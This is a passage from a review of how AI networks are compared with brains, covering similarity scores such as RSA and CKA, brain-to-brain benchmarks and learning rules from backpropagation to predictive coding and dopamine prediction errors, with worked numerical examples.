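The clustered networks also behaved differently in ways that the first three scores didn't detect. The sets of units they relied on for different digits were more separate, and they recognised slightly fewer heavily blurred digits (28%, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks). The additional objective also sharpened the units' preferences, so the experiment can't show whether the clusters or the sharper preferences caused these differences.

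RSA and CKA do respond somewhat to such changes. When the team made the additional objective five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, while the organisation measure fell to 0.284. The experiment shows that RSA and CKA can remain high when the organisation measure is low, but not how often this happens in practice.

Recordings from mice suggest that the problem is not limited to small networks. Bertram and colleagues found that 5% of the recorded neurons in the retina or visual cortex could reproduce the whole population's scores almost perfectly. Neurons in the retina form clusters that correspond to known cell types, so a sample can leave out most of these types and still score highly. The organisation measure detects such omissions, but nobody has yet validated it in comparisons between a model and a brain.

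### A second brain as the standard

A score of 0.6 means little without knowing what a good score would be. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should resemble a brain as closely as another brain does. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The new test also covers internal activity:

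1. Choose a similarity score and compute it for every pair of animals or people, with a correction for noise.
2. Compute the same score between the model and each animal or person.
3. Test statistically whether the two sets of values differ. The model passes if the test finds no difference and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from each other.

A model of a whole organism must also pass on behaviour, but a model of one brain area need not.

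The proposal gives researchers a shared standard for success and shows which benchmarks leave models little room to improve. According to Feather and colleagues, models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common recordings from monkey IT and mouse visual cortex, but they fall well short in the auditory cortex, the language areas and part of the monkey frontal cortex.

The test can be too lenient when data are scarce, because failing to find a difference counts in the model's favour. With three animals and a symmetric score, there are three brain-to-brain values and three model-to-brain values. Six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every model-to-brain value is worse than every brain-to-brain value, a two-sided rank test gives p = 2/20 = 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Requiring the model to show no systematic gap should catch this case,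 but the researcher has to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

Feather and colleagues reply that this is a weakness of the data, and that models that pass should be tested with new stimuli and new scores. They also accept that passing cannot prove a model right, since science can only rule models out. Several models can still pass the same test, as happened with linear predictivity in the video study by Höfling and colleagues. Their stricter test of an area's profile, run with RSA, drastically reduced the number of candidate models for most areas.

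*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison with other people's brains. If a visual area's activity has two independent components, one that follows brightness and one that follows edges, a model that predicts only brightness could have the same average score as one that predicts only edges. The team therefore examined which components each model recovers and whether other people's brains recover the same ones.

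The study used brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs, and identified reproducible patterns of activity from repeated viewings. It then compared trained networks with untrained copies that had random weights. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions predicted brain activity with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, they differed more in the components each recovered than 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains did. The trained network recovered more in 21 of those 23.

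Unlike a single score, this method can reveal a tie between a trained and an untrained network. It requires repeated recordings, and the team tested it only in early and intermediate visual areas. It also does not show what the recovered components represent or what architecture produced them.

### Using the mappings that connect real brains

Another remedy is to choose the type of fit by comparing brains with each other. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, look for the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's activity from another's as accurately as possible, then use the same set to compare the model with the brain. Mappings that are too strict make the same brain area look different in two animals, while mappings that are too flexible make different areas look alike.

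The first test used copies of one network with different starting weights. Linear mappings between the copies worked only moderately well in the middle layers, although these layers did the same job in each copy. The cause was the activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its summed input. A linear mapping related the copies almost perfectly before this step, but not after it.

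A small example shows why. Suppose one unit receives the input x, a unit in another copy receives −x, and both apply the function ln(1 + e^z) to their input z. As x rises from −2 to −1, the first unit's output rises by 0.19 and the second's falls by 0.81. As x rises from 1 to 2, the first rises by 0.81 and the second falls by 0.19, so no straight line relates the two outputs. The team's "zippering" mapping undoes the function, applies a linear mapping and then applies the function again. It predicted one copy from another better than a linear mapping did, and also separated different layers more clearly. The function's nonlinearity may partly explain why one AlexNet scored poorly as a predictor of another.

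In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of zippering again predicted one animal's activity from the others' better than linear mappings did. In human brain scans it did not, perhaps because each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. Soft matching, the strict score that pairs individual units, did worst in both.

Thobani and colleagues also recommend predicting the model from the brain, as well as the brain from the model. Suppose a brain area represents only shape, and a model represents shape and colour. The model predicts the brain perfectly because the fit ignores colour, but the brain cannot predict the model's colour units. In one test, a set of networks got almost the same scores for predicting the brain. Predicting the networks from the brain gave higher scores to those that had learned to place units with similar responses near each other, as the cortex does.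 But a low score in this direction can be misleading, because colour might be represented in neurons that nobody recorded.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and identification need not conflict. They mostly tested whether a mapping can tell one brain area or layer from another, while Avitan and Golan, whose study seems to contradict this conclusion, tested whether it can tell 20 separately designed networks apart. A mapping could do well on the first task and still confuse a transformer with a convolutional network.

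The disagreement with Wu and colleagues is more direct, because they used the same collection of human brain scans. They found that stricter scores, including soft matching, separated visual areas better than linear predictivity did. One likely reason is that they fitted the linear mapping without a penalty on large weights, which makes it more prone to fitting noise, whereas Thobani and colleagues used a penalty. The ranking of scores may therefore depend on details of the fitting procedure.

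The choice of mappings also depends on knowing the boundaries between brain areas, and the copies of a network may not vary the way real animals do. Thobani and colleagues compared a few familiar mappings and have not shown that any of them is the strictest possible.

### Combining scores

Wu and colleagues also tried using several scores at once. They grouped 35 vision networks trained on ImageNet into families by architecture and type of training. For each score, they measured d′, the gap between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the values. RSA had a d′ of 3.95, CKA 3.91, soft matching 3.59 and linear predictivity 2.09.

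They then combined the scores with a method from genetics. For each score, the method builds a network linking models that are close neighbours. It then repeatedly adjusts each network towards the others, which strengthens links that several scores support and weakens those that only one supports. The combined measure reached a d′ of 12.42 for the families and 21.45 for areas of the human visual cortex. A simple average of the scores did much worse.

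The increase is partly due to the method itself, which strengthens links between neighbours and so pulls groups apart. It shows that the families are distinct, but not that the method would pick the right model of a brain three times as reliably. The combined measure also grouped together networks trained without labels, whether convolutional networks or transformers. Someone using it to identify a brain area's architecture might therefore learn more about how the area learned than about its architecture. Wu and colleagues advise keeping the individual scores, because the combined score does not show which kind of similarity two systems share.

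### Choosing better images

The choice of images affects identification as much as the choice of score. Han and colleagues computed their index for four sets of images: synthetic objects, photographs from ImageNet, photographs from the web, and textures and noise. The index identified the target worst with textures and noise, even for the early layers that correspond to V1 and V2, although Brain-Score used such images for those areas. It did as well or better with web photographs as with ImageNet, so the images need not come from the target's training set. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of its poor result.

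Natural images are easy to add, but they contain the regularities that make different networks respond alike. Avitan and Golan therefore recommend images on which the candidate models disagree. If every model predicts that people will pick the hammer as the odd one out from a hammer, a cat and a dog, that trial cannot distinguish the models, however many people take part. An experimenter can search for the three pictures on which the models' predictions differ most, and update the search as answers come in. This makes each trial more informative, but it can only distinguish between models already being considered.

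Han and colleagues suggest designing images to test a specific architectural feature. A unit in an early convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the image, so a spot far outside that patch should not change its response to a spot inside it, whereas it could in a network that connects every position to every other. Units in deeper convolutional layers also receive input from most of the image, and feedback loops in the cortex carry signals over long distances. The test would therefore be most informative in early visual areas, in the first moments after the spots appear.

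## How brains and AI systems learn from errors

Even well-chosen images test only what a network has learned, so comparing how brains and AI systems learn requires separate evidence. Most of the debate concerns the learning rule. After a mistake, some connections should change and others should not, and finding the responsible ones is called the credit assignment problem. Nearly all modern AI solves it with backpropagation. A sceptical 1989 essay by Francis Crick helped persuade many scientists that the brain cannot work this way, and the argument has continued since.

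### Backpropagation with one hidden layer

Take a network with inputs x_i, one layer of hidden units h_j and outputs y_k. The weights V lead from the inputs to the hidden units, and the weights W lead from the hidden units to the outputs:

a_j = Σ_i V_ji · x_i,  h_j = σ(a_j),  y_k = Σ_j W_kj · h_j.

The objective is to reduce the loss ½ Σ_k (t_k − y_k)², where t_k is the target for output k. Let e_k = t_k − y_k be the error at that output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The weight W_kj affects only output k, and raising it slightly raises y_k by h_j times as much, so

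ΔW_kj = η · e_k · h_j.

The weight V_ji acts by a longer route. Raising it changes the summed input a_j in proportion to x_i. That changes h_j in proportion to the slope σ′(a_j), which changes every output k in proportion to W_kj. Multiplying the effects along each route and adding up the routes gives

ΔV_ji = η · (Σ_k W_kj · e_k) · σ′(a_j) · x_i.

The sum in brackets carries the output errors back to hidden unit j. A deeper network repeats this step layer by layer.

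*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Suppose one input (the river) drives one linear hidden unit, which drives a sound output and a smell output, and the input and all three weights are 1. Both predictions are then 1, the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and the errors are −1 and 0. The error signal for the hidden unit is 1·(−1) + 1·0 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the input weight and the sound weight fall to 0.9, and the smell weight stays at 1. On the next visit, the sound prediction improves to 0.81, but the smell prediction, which was correct, falls to 0.9.

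### What backpropagation demands of synapses

A synapse onto an output unit could plausibly follow its rule, since it needs only the activity of the cell that sends the signal and the error of the cell that receives it. A synapse onto a hidden unit needs more, and backpropagation makes three demands that synapses are not known to meet:

- **Feedback weights equal to forward weights.** The rule for V contains W, the strengths of synapses on other cells. A separate feedback path would need the same strengths, and would have to keep up as W changes. This is called the weight transport problem.
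- **An error signal specific to each neuron.** The sum in brackets differs from one hidden unit to the next and can be positive or negative. (The cerebellum, where each output cell has its own climbing fibre, is a special case.)
- **Separate phases for activity and learning.** A computer calculates all the activities, holds them fixed, sends the errors back and then changes the weights. Neurons in the cortex receive forward and feedback signals at the same time.

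### Random feedback weights

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues removed the demand for equal weights in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). Their rule, feedback alignment, sends the error back through a fixed table of random weights B:

ΔV_ji = η · (Σ_k B_jk · e_k) · σ′(a_j) · x_i.

Learning still works if, on average, eᵀWBe > 0, which means that the signal the hidden layer receives points within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send. In the river example, a feedback weight of 0.5 from the sound output lowers the input weight by 0.05, a smaller step in the right direction. A feedback weight of −0.5 wrongly raises the input weight. But as *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) describes, the forward weights of a shallow network gradually align with the feedback weights, so the network comes to approximate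 backpropagation.

Feedback alignment performs worse as networks get deeper, although normalising each layer's output has brought some architectures close to the performance of standard training. This weakness matters because the primate visual system has many stages. Feedback alignment also leaves the other two demands in place, because each hidden unit still receives its own error signal by a separate route.

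### Predictive coding and its error neurons

A predictive coding network supplies the specific error signal with dedicated cells. Each layer l has representation neurons with activity x_l and error neurons with activity ε_l, which compare x_l with a prediction from the neighbouring layer:

ε_l = x_l − W_l · f(x_{l−1}).

The network adjusts its activity to reduce the total squared error, E = ½ Σ_l ‖ε_l‖², and then adjusts its weights to reduce it further:

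Δx_l = ρ · [−ε_l + f′(x_l) ⊙ (W_{l+1}ᵀ · ε_{l+1})]  and  ΔW_l = η · ε_l · f(x_{l−1})ᵀ,

where ρ sets the speed of settling and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. The weight change is the product of one error neuron's activity and one input, and both are available at the synapse.

In theories of sensory cortex, predictions travel from higher areas to lower ones, so V2 would predict the activity of V1, and errors travel up. In networks that learn to label pictures, predictions travel up and errors travel down. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) point out in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that the two cases differ only in which end of the hierarchy receives the stimulus.

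The feedback term still contains W_{l+1}ᵀ, so predictive coding still needs equal forward and feedback weights. Song and colleagues argue that weights that start equal could stay equal, because the forward and feedback connections between the same two neurons receive the same change. If all weights also decay slowly, an initial difference fades. This requires every cell to connect back to each cell that contacts it, which is a strong assumption about anatomy.

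Another difficulty is that errors can be negative but firing rates cannot. In *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, Kataoka and Doya (2026) trace part of the problem to the assumption that all quantities follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which gives neurons linear responses that can go below zero. With a wider class of distributions, representation neurons can have any smooth, increasing response curve, including curves that never fall below zero. The errors in their model are still differences and can be negative, so the brain would need separate cells for positive and negative errors, or cells that signal a negative error by firing less than usual.

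### Settling before learning

A predictive coding network can learn in two different ways, depending on how long its activity settles before the weights change. In the river example, the outputs are fixed at their targets, 0 for sound and 1 for smell, while the hidden unit is free to move. If the hidden unit takes only one tiny step from its starting value of 1, its error is a scaled-down copy of backpropagation's −1. If it settles completely, it reaches ⅔, the value that minimises E. The errors are then −⅓ at the hidden unit, −⅔ at the sound output and +⅓ at the smell output. The smell output has an error only because the hidden unit moved. This error strengthens the smell weight, which compensates for the weaker input weight.

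Song and colleagues call this principle prospective configuration. The network first finds the activity it should have after learning and then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. Earlier work treated this change in activity as a nuisance and suppressed it to stay close to backpropagation.

The team measured the side effects of learning by the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the outputs moved and the direction of the target. A value of 1 means the outputs moved straight towards the target. Prospective configuration scored higher than backpropagation, and the gap widened in deeper networks. It also reduced test error faster in a 15-layer network that classified pictures, learned better from single examples, and forgot less when two tasks alternated. The comparison is fair because the team chose the best learning rate separately for each method. However, the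 tasks were small by the standards of modern AI, and settling takes extra computation.

The team then turned to an earlier experiment on human behaviour, in which people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it one way against a blue background and the opposite way against a red one. Later they felt the "blue" force against a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. Backpropagation cannot reproduce this in the team's small network. The hidden unit for the blue context is inactive while the background is red, and backpropagation multiplies the error by that unit's activity, which is zero, so the unit's output weights don't change. With prospective configuration, the force activates the "blue" unit through connections learned in training, so its weights can change.

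This test is a useful comparison of two learning rules in one architecture, but it provides weaker evidence about the brain. A recurrent network trained by backpropagation can also use feedback to infer its current context through its activity alone. The result therefore rules out backpropagation in a feedforward network more clearly than backpropagation in general.

### One signal for every synapse

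Three-factor rules give up the neuron-specific error altogether. The first two factors are the activities on either side of the synapse, and their product leaves a temporary mark, the eligibility trace E. The third is a signal M that reaches many synapses at once, such as a release of dopamine:

τ · dE/dt = −E + (input activity) · (output activity)  and  Δw = η · M · E.

The trace allows learning from delayed results. If τ is 2 seconds and the reward arrives 1 second after the activity, 61% of the trace remains. This kind of rule needs no feedback weights or separate phases.

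The drawback is poor credit assignment. In the river example, if M is −1, meaning only that something went wrong, all three weights fall by the same amount because all three synapses were active. The table compares the rules after one step, with learning rates chosen so that the predicted sound falls to about 0.81 under every rule (0.25 for prospective configuration and 0.1 for the others).

| Rule | Input weight | Sound weight | Smell weight | New sound prediction | New smell prediction | Cosine with target |
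|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.885 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| Three-factor rule, one shared signal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.707 |

Random variation across trials can eventually show which synapses matter, because some happen to be more active when the outcome is good. Larger networks need more trials.

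The third factor can also be local. In the hippocampus, a single plateau potential, a long-lasting electrical event in a cell's outer dendrites, strengthens inputs that were active within seconds of it. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) describes the plateau as an instructive signal that occurs under certain conditions, including suitable levels of neuromodulators, and reports that the input can come before or after it. Since each cell has its own plateaus, they could guide learning separately in each neuron.

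### Two theories from 2026

Max and colleagues built a model of the cortex that stays close to backpropagation. Pyramidal cells in layer 5 represent information, and those in layers 2 and 3 carry errors. Error neurons in one area send signals directly to error neurons in the next, where the circuit multiplies them by the slope σ′, as in the equation for V. Activity and learning run continuously, without phases, and error neurons don't need to match representation neurons one to one.

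When trained to imitate artificial networks with up to five layers of connections, the model matched a network trained by backpropagation throughout. Two rival models, in which errors arise inside the dendrites of the representation neurons, did worse once errors had to cross more than two areas. On the hardest task, even backpropagation could not make use of all the layers, so the comparison is uninformative there. The simulation also leaves part of the weight transport problem unsolved. A published learning rule could align the feedback weights with the forward weights, but to save computation, the simulation used noisy copies of the forward weights instead. The simulation also did not address how cells signal negative errors.

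O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, rejects error neurons. In his theory, all neurons represent the current state of the world, and the error is a change in their activity over time. A cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. In the first half, the cortex generates a prediction of what comes next, which appears in the pulvinar. Then a burst of activity from cells in lower cortical areas replaces the prediction with what actually happened. Feedback connections spread the change, and each synapse follows a rule of the form

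Δw = η · (input activity) · (activity at outcome − activity at prediction).

This removes the need for a separate error pathway. It still uses two phases, but the bursts physically cause them. Feedback connections must still roughly mirror the forward ones for the difference between the phases to approximate the gradient.

O'Reilly and three colleagues tested the rule on pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. They drove both neurons at either 25 or 50 impulses per second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100 milliseconds, and repeated this sequence ten times. A rise from 25 to 50 strengthened the synapse, a fall from 50 to 25 weakened it, and a constant rate caused no net change. On the standard account, more activity means more strengthening, so a constant 50 should have had the largest effect. Because the experimenters imposed the activity patterns on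 the cells, the result shows that synapses can respond to a change over time, but not whether such changes carry errors in an animal that is learning. The proposed chemical mechanism, in which a fast enzyme competes with a slow one, also depends on assumed speeds for the two enzymes.

O'Reilly's broader claim, that only his theory offers a sufficient account, rests on the premise that only backpropagation is known to scale to human-level intelligence. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, agree that the largest working systems all rely on backpropagation or close relatives. They add that today's chips suit it and run sparse, local learning rules inefficiently. Backpropagation's dominance is therefore partly due to hardware, which is a weak guide to what evolution could build from neurons.

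### Teaching signals for single neurons

Testing for neuron-specific errors is difficult because nobody knows how a given neuron in the cortex contributes to behaviour. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT avoided this problem by choosing how particular neurons would contribute. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) connected a few neurons in each of six mice to a computer that controlled a striped pattern on a screen. MIT reported that *Nature* published the final version on 25 February 2026.

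The team picked 8 or 10 layer 5 neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and split them at random into two groups, P+ and P−. Activity in the P+ neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the P− neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water. Over two weeks the mice became faster and more accurate, mostly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons.

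The output of this interface is the average activity of P+ neurons minus that of P− neurons, so the experimenters had in effect set W to a positive value for P+ neurons and an equal negative value for P− neurons. According to the equation for hidden weights, the two groups should therefore receive error signals of opposite sign under backpropagation, whereas a broadcast signal would be the same for both.

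The researchers looked for the signals in the apical dendrites, which receive much of the feedback from other areas. They measured calcium, a marker of activity, in the outer dendrite and near the cell body at almost the same time. The two usually rose together, so the researchers fitted a line to their relative sizes and used deviations from it to measure how much the dendrite was amplifying or weakening the signal. From these deviations, a classifier distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the two seconds before the outcome, its accuracy was 57%. The effects were small and spread over many cells.

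The difference between the groups was clearer. While the error was shrinking, the dendrites of P+ neurons were relatively amplified and those of P− neurons relatively weakened, and the pattern reversed while the error was growing. This held in all six mice, and among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. When the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the outer dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice did not learn normally. The team had recalibrated the interface with the light on, so lower activity alone did not put the target out of reach. The extra inhibition may still have disturbed the neurons in ways unrelated to teaching.

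The recorded signals do not fit backpropagation in one respect, because they followed the change in the error instead of its size. Under backpropagation, the signal to a P+ neuron stays positive as long as the output is short of the target, whether the gap is widening or closing. Francioni and colleagues therefore consider other rules possible, including target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error. They also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only affect the neurons' activity at that moment.

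An experiment on movement makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a tone and then moved both spouts, so that the old tongue movement often hit the wrong one. The median share of such errors on trials that called for the right-hand spout rose from 6% to 42%. The mice made a corrective movement after some errors but not others. Distinct activity in the outermost dendrites of layer 5 neurons was selectively associated with the corrections, whereas a pure error signal should have followed both kinds of mistake. The study covered a different area, the premotor cortex, and the animals had no computer interface, so it does not directly contradict Francioni and colleagues. It shows that a dendritic signal after a mistake can be tied to the next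 action.

### Two plasticity rules in one neuron

All the rules so far apply one formula to every synapse of the same type. *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama, 2025) found that a single neuron uses at least two rules. The study followed individual synapses on layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the motor cortex of mice. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever when they heard a tone, while one sensor measured the signals arriving at each synapse and another measured the neuron's activity (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*).

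Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, tended to grow stronger if they were active when the neuron fired. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to grow stronger if they were active together with their neighbours. In simplified form,

basal: Δw_i ∝ x_i · y  and  apical: Δw_i ∝ x_i · (activity of nearby synapses),

where y is the neuron's own firing. The researchers then prevented some neurons from firing. Strengthening of the basal synapses diminished, as the basal formula implies, and the apical synapses were unaffected. An earlier study of a different area and task also found a split. After mice had learned to fear a sound, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, saw larger responses to sound in the outer dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons but not in the basal ones.

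The measurements don't fully support Takaki Komiyama's statement to UC San Diego that the discovery fundamentally changes how scientists understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The team related synaptic strengthening to patterns of joint activity, and neither formula includes an error term. An error signal could still act through that activity, for example by determining which apical synapses are active together. The result does undermine unqualified claims that "the cortex learns by rule X". Such claims need to specify which synapses they cover, just as architectural claims need to specify cell types.

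### Are there error neurons in sensory cortex?

Predictive coding and the model of Max and colleagues require neurons that signal errors. Max and colleagues list reports of responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. Many of these responses come from pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. Error-signaling neurons also emerged in simulated recurrent networks that had to save energy.

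*Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener, 2012) describes an experiment in which mice ran through a virtual corridor whose walls moved past at the speed they ran. When the walls briefly stopped while a mouse kept running, some neurons responded strongly, as if to the difference between expected and seen motion.

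Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem offered a simpler explanation in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* (2021). They showed mice stripes that moved independently of the animals' running, then stopped the stripes unexpectedly. Neurons still responded to the stop, more strongly during running, and the responsive cells were more likely to prefer slow movement. A cell that prefers slow stripes and is more active during running would respond in Keller's corridor without computing any prediction. Adaptation could also explain the results of many mismatch experiments, since a neuron whose response weakens as a stimulus repeats will respond more to a new one.

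O'Reilly objects that predictions, outcomes and errors would need separate populations of neurons and separate routes between areas. He finds no significant evidence of this separation in the cortex, where nearly everything connects to everything. He adds that in standard predictive coding only errors travel up the hierarchy, although higher areas clearly represent the stimulus itself. The model of Max and colleagues avoids the second problem because its areas exchange representations and errors in separate streams.

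Both theories predict that activity changes after a surprise, so a burst of activity at that point cannot distinguish them. Predictable stimuli are more informative. When a strong stimulus arrives exactly as predicted, an error neuron should return to its resting level, while a neuron of the kind O'Reilly describes should keep firing at a steady rate in proportion to the stimulus. Experimenters would have to rule out adaptation, for instance by using a cue rather than repetition to make the stimulus predictable.

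### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The best-known match between a brain signal and a learning algorithm concerns reward. Temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists developed for learning from delayed rewards, assigns each situation s a value V(s), an estimate of the reward still to come. At each moment it computes an error,

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It then raises or lowers V(s_t) by η · δ_t.

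Suppose a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and let γ be 1. Before learning, all values are 0 and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the value of the light is 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the light, which arrives without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice does not come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

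Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys follow this pattern. The cells fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the cells responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due. This drop was the most telling result because no stimulus occurred at that moment to cause it.

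Such a correlation does not show that the signal causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested for a causal role in rats in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013). Animals that already expect a reward from one cue normally learn little about a second cue presented with it, because the expected reward produces no prediction error. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at the time of the expected reward, the rats did learn about the second cue.

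Two studies from one group suggest that dopamine matches a prediction error less completely than textbooks imply. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that dopamine reflects a backward-looking calculation, in which the animal works out what tends to precede rewards. They found that the dopamine response to rewards delivered at random times grew as mice gained experience, whereas a prediction error should not grow. Dennis Burke and colleagues reported in *Few-shot learning* (2023) that mice given one-tenth as many pairings of cue and reward over the same total time learned about as much from one pairing as other mice did from ten. Versions of temporal-difference learning in which learning depends on the number of trials cannot explain this result.

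Defenders reply that the predictions depend on how the animal divides time into situations, which the formula leaves open. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. Responses to the original cue weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another cue announced them. This contradicted Jeong's model, but temporal-difference learning could explain it once the researchers suitably described the gaps between trials. The reply is fair, but a theory is harder to refute when researchers can choose its list of situations after seeing the results, so the list needs support from separate evidence.

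Will Dabney and colleagues found in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how much reward it takes to turn a dip in firing into a burst. Together, the neurons could represent a range of possible rewards, as a newer type of AI algorithm does, and not only the average. Paul Masset and colleagues found in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025) that individual neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, as if each had its own discount factor γ. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a separate dopamine signal in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). This signal, in the rear part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine, reflects how unexpected an action is, regardless of reward.

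These findings show that dopamine signals vary more than a single broadcast number would, but not that each receiving neuron gets its own signal. Harnett calls learning through neuromodulators inefficient because all the neurons get the same signal. Francioni and colleagues still name dopamine as a possible source of the signals in the dendrites they studied. The P+ and P− neurons lay side by side, so released dopamine would reach both groups alike. It could produce signals of opposite sign only if something else, such as each neuron's own recent activity, made their dendrites respond differently. Measuring dopamine in the same tissue during the task would show whether it follows the error.

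## Can a learning rule be read from neural recordings?

Most neural recordings come from animals that have already learned a task, or from adults after years of ordinary seeing and moving. These recordings show the result of learning, but a learning rule describes how each connection changes during learning, and different rules can produce the same result. Suppose a circuit computes y = w·x and must give 7 when x is 1. Gradient descent raises w smoothly towards 7. Under a trial-and-error rule, which nudges w at random and keeps the changes that reduce the error, w changes irregularly but also ends near 7. A recording made after training cannot distinguish the two rules.

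Larger networks can solve a task in many ways, so the learning rule may affect their final activity. But the architecture, the objective and the starting weights affect it too. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which the average responses of adult monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex were not enough to distinguish many classes of learning rule, even with the architecture held fixed.

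### Classifying rules in simulated networks

Nayebi and colleagues asked what an experimenter would have to measure to identify a learning rule. They trained 1,056 networks, 264 with each of four rules. Two were versions of backpropagation, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The others were feedback alignment and a related rule, information alignment. The networks covered ten architectures. Some learned to label photographs, some learned to recognise spoken words, and others learned from photographs without labels.

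At 21 points in training, the team recorded statistics, such as the median or variance, of each layer's weights, its activity, and how much its output changed with its input. They trained a classifier on three-quarters of these records to identify the learning rule, then tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier, which combines many decision trees, hardly ever confused the rules, and it did similarly well using any one of the three measurements alone. It also worked on architectures absent from its training data. It did worst when it was trained on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them.

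A few measurements spread across the whole of learning were more useful for identifying the learning rule than the same number taken close together. Activity remained informative when the team added noise and sampled only several hundred units, a number that electrodes can record. Weights stopped being useful with just a little noise, which matters because synapses are hard to measure precisely.

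The classifier is hard to apply to brains because it needs examples whose learning rule is already known, and nobody has such examples from brains. It would also assign a brain that uses a fifth rule to one of the four. The team left out simple Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, and random trial and error, because neither trains large networks well. That is a sensible reason in engineering, but the brain may still use either rule.

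### Changing the output weights

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, did without labelled examples by working out what each rule predicts. With a brain-computer interface like that of Francioni and colleagues, the experimenter sets the output weights W, which here move a cursor, and can suddenly change them. An animal that learns from the cursor's error needs an internal estimate, M, of how each neuron affects the cursor. Just after a change, M is bound to be imperfect. An animal that learns by trial and error from reward needs no such estimate. In simplified form, the activity of the neurons should shift in these directions:

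error-based: Δh ∝ M · e  and  reward-based, on average: Δh ∝ Wᵀ · e,

where e is the cursor's error.

Suppose two neurons each push the cursor to the right with a weight of 1, but the animal estimates their weights as 1 and 0. If the cursor falls short, an error-based rule raises only the first neuron's activity, while a reward-based rule raises both. If the estimates are instead 1 and 0.9, the two rules predict directions of change with a cosine of 0.999, which no realistic recording could separate.

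Portes and colleagues tested the idea on simulated recurrent networks that moved a cursor to one of four targets. They trained each network with one set of output weights, switched to another, and let it relearn with either rule. From the activity before and after relearning they estimated how the network's moment-to-moment dynamics had changed, and correlated that change with each prediction. The correct rule generally gave the higher correlation. (They report correlations rather than a rate of correct identifications.)

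The method needs the activity of many neurons before, during and after learning, along with the cursor's errors and W. The experimenter can estimate M from the animal's activity under the old output weights. The method failed in three conditions:

- when M came to resemble W, as it does if the animal improves its estimate during learning;
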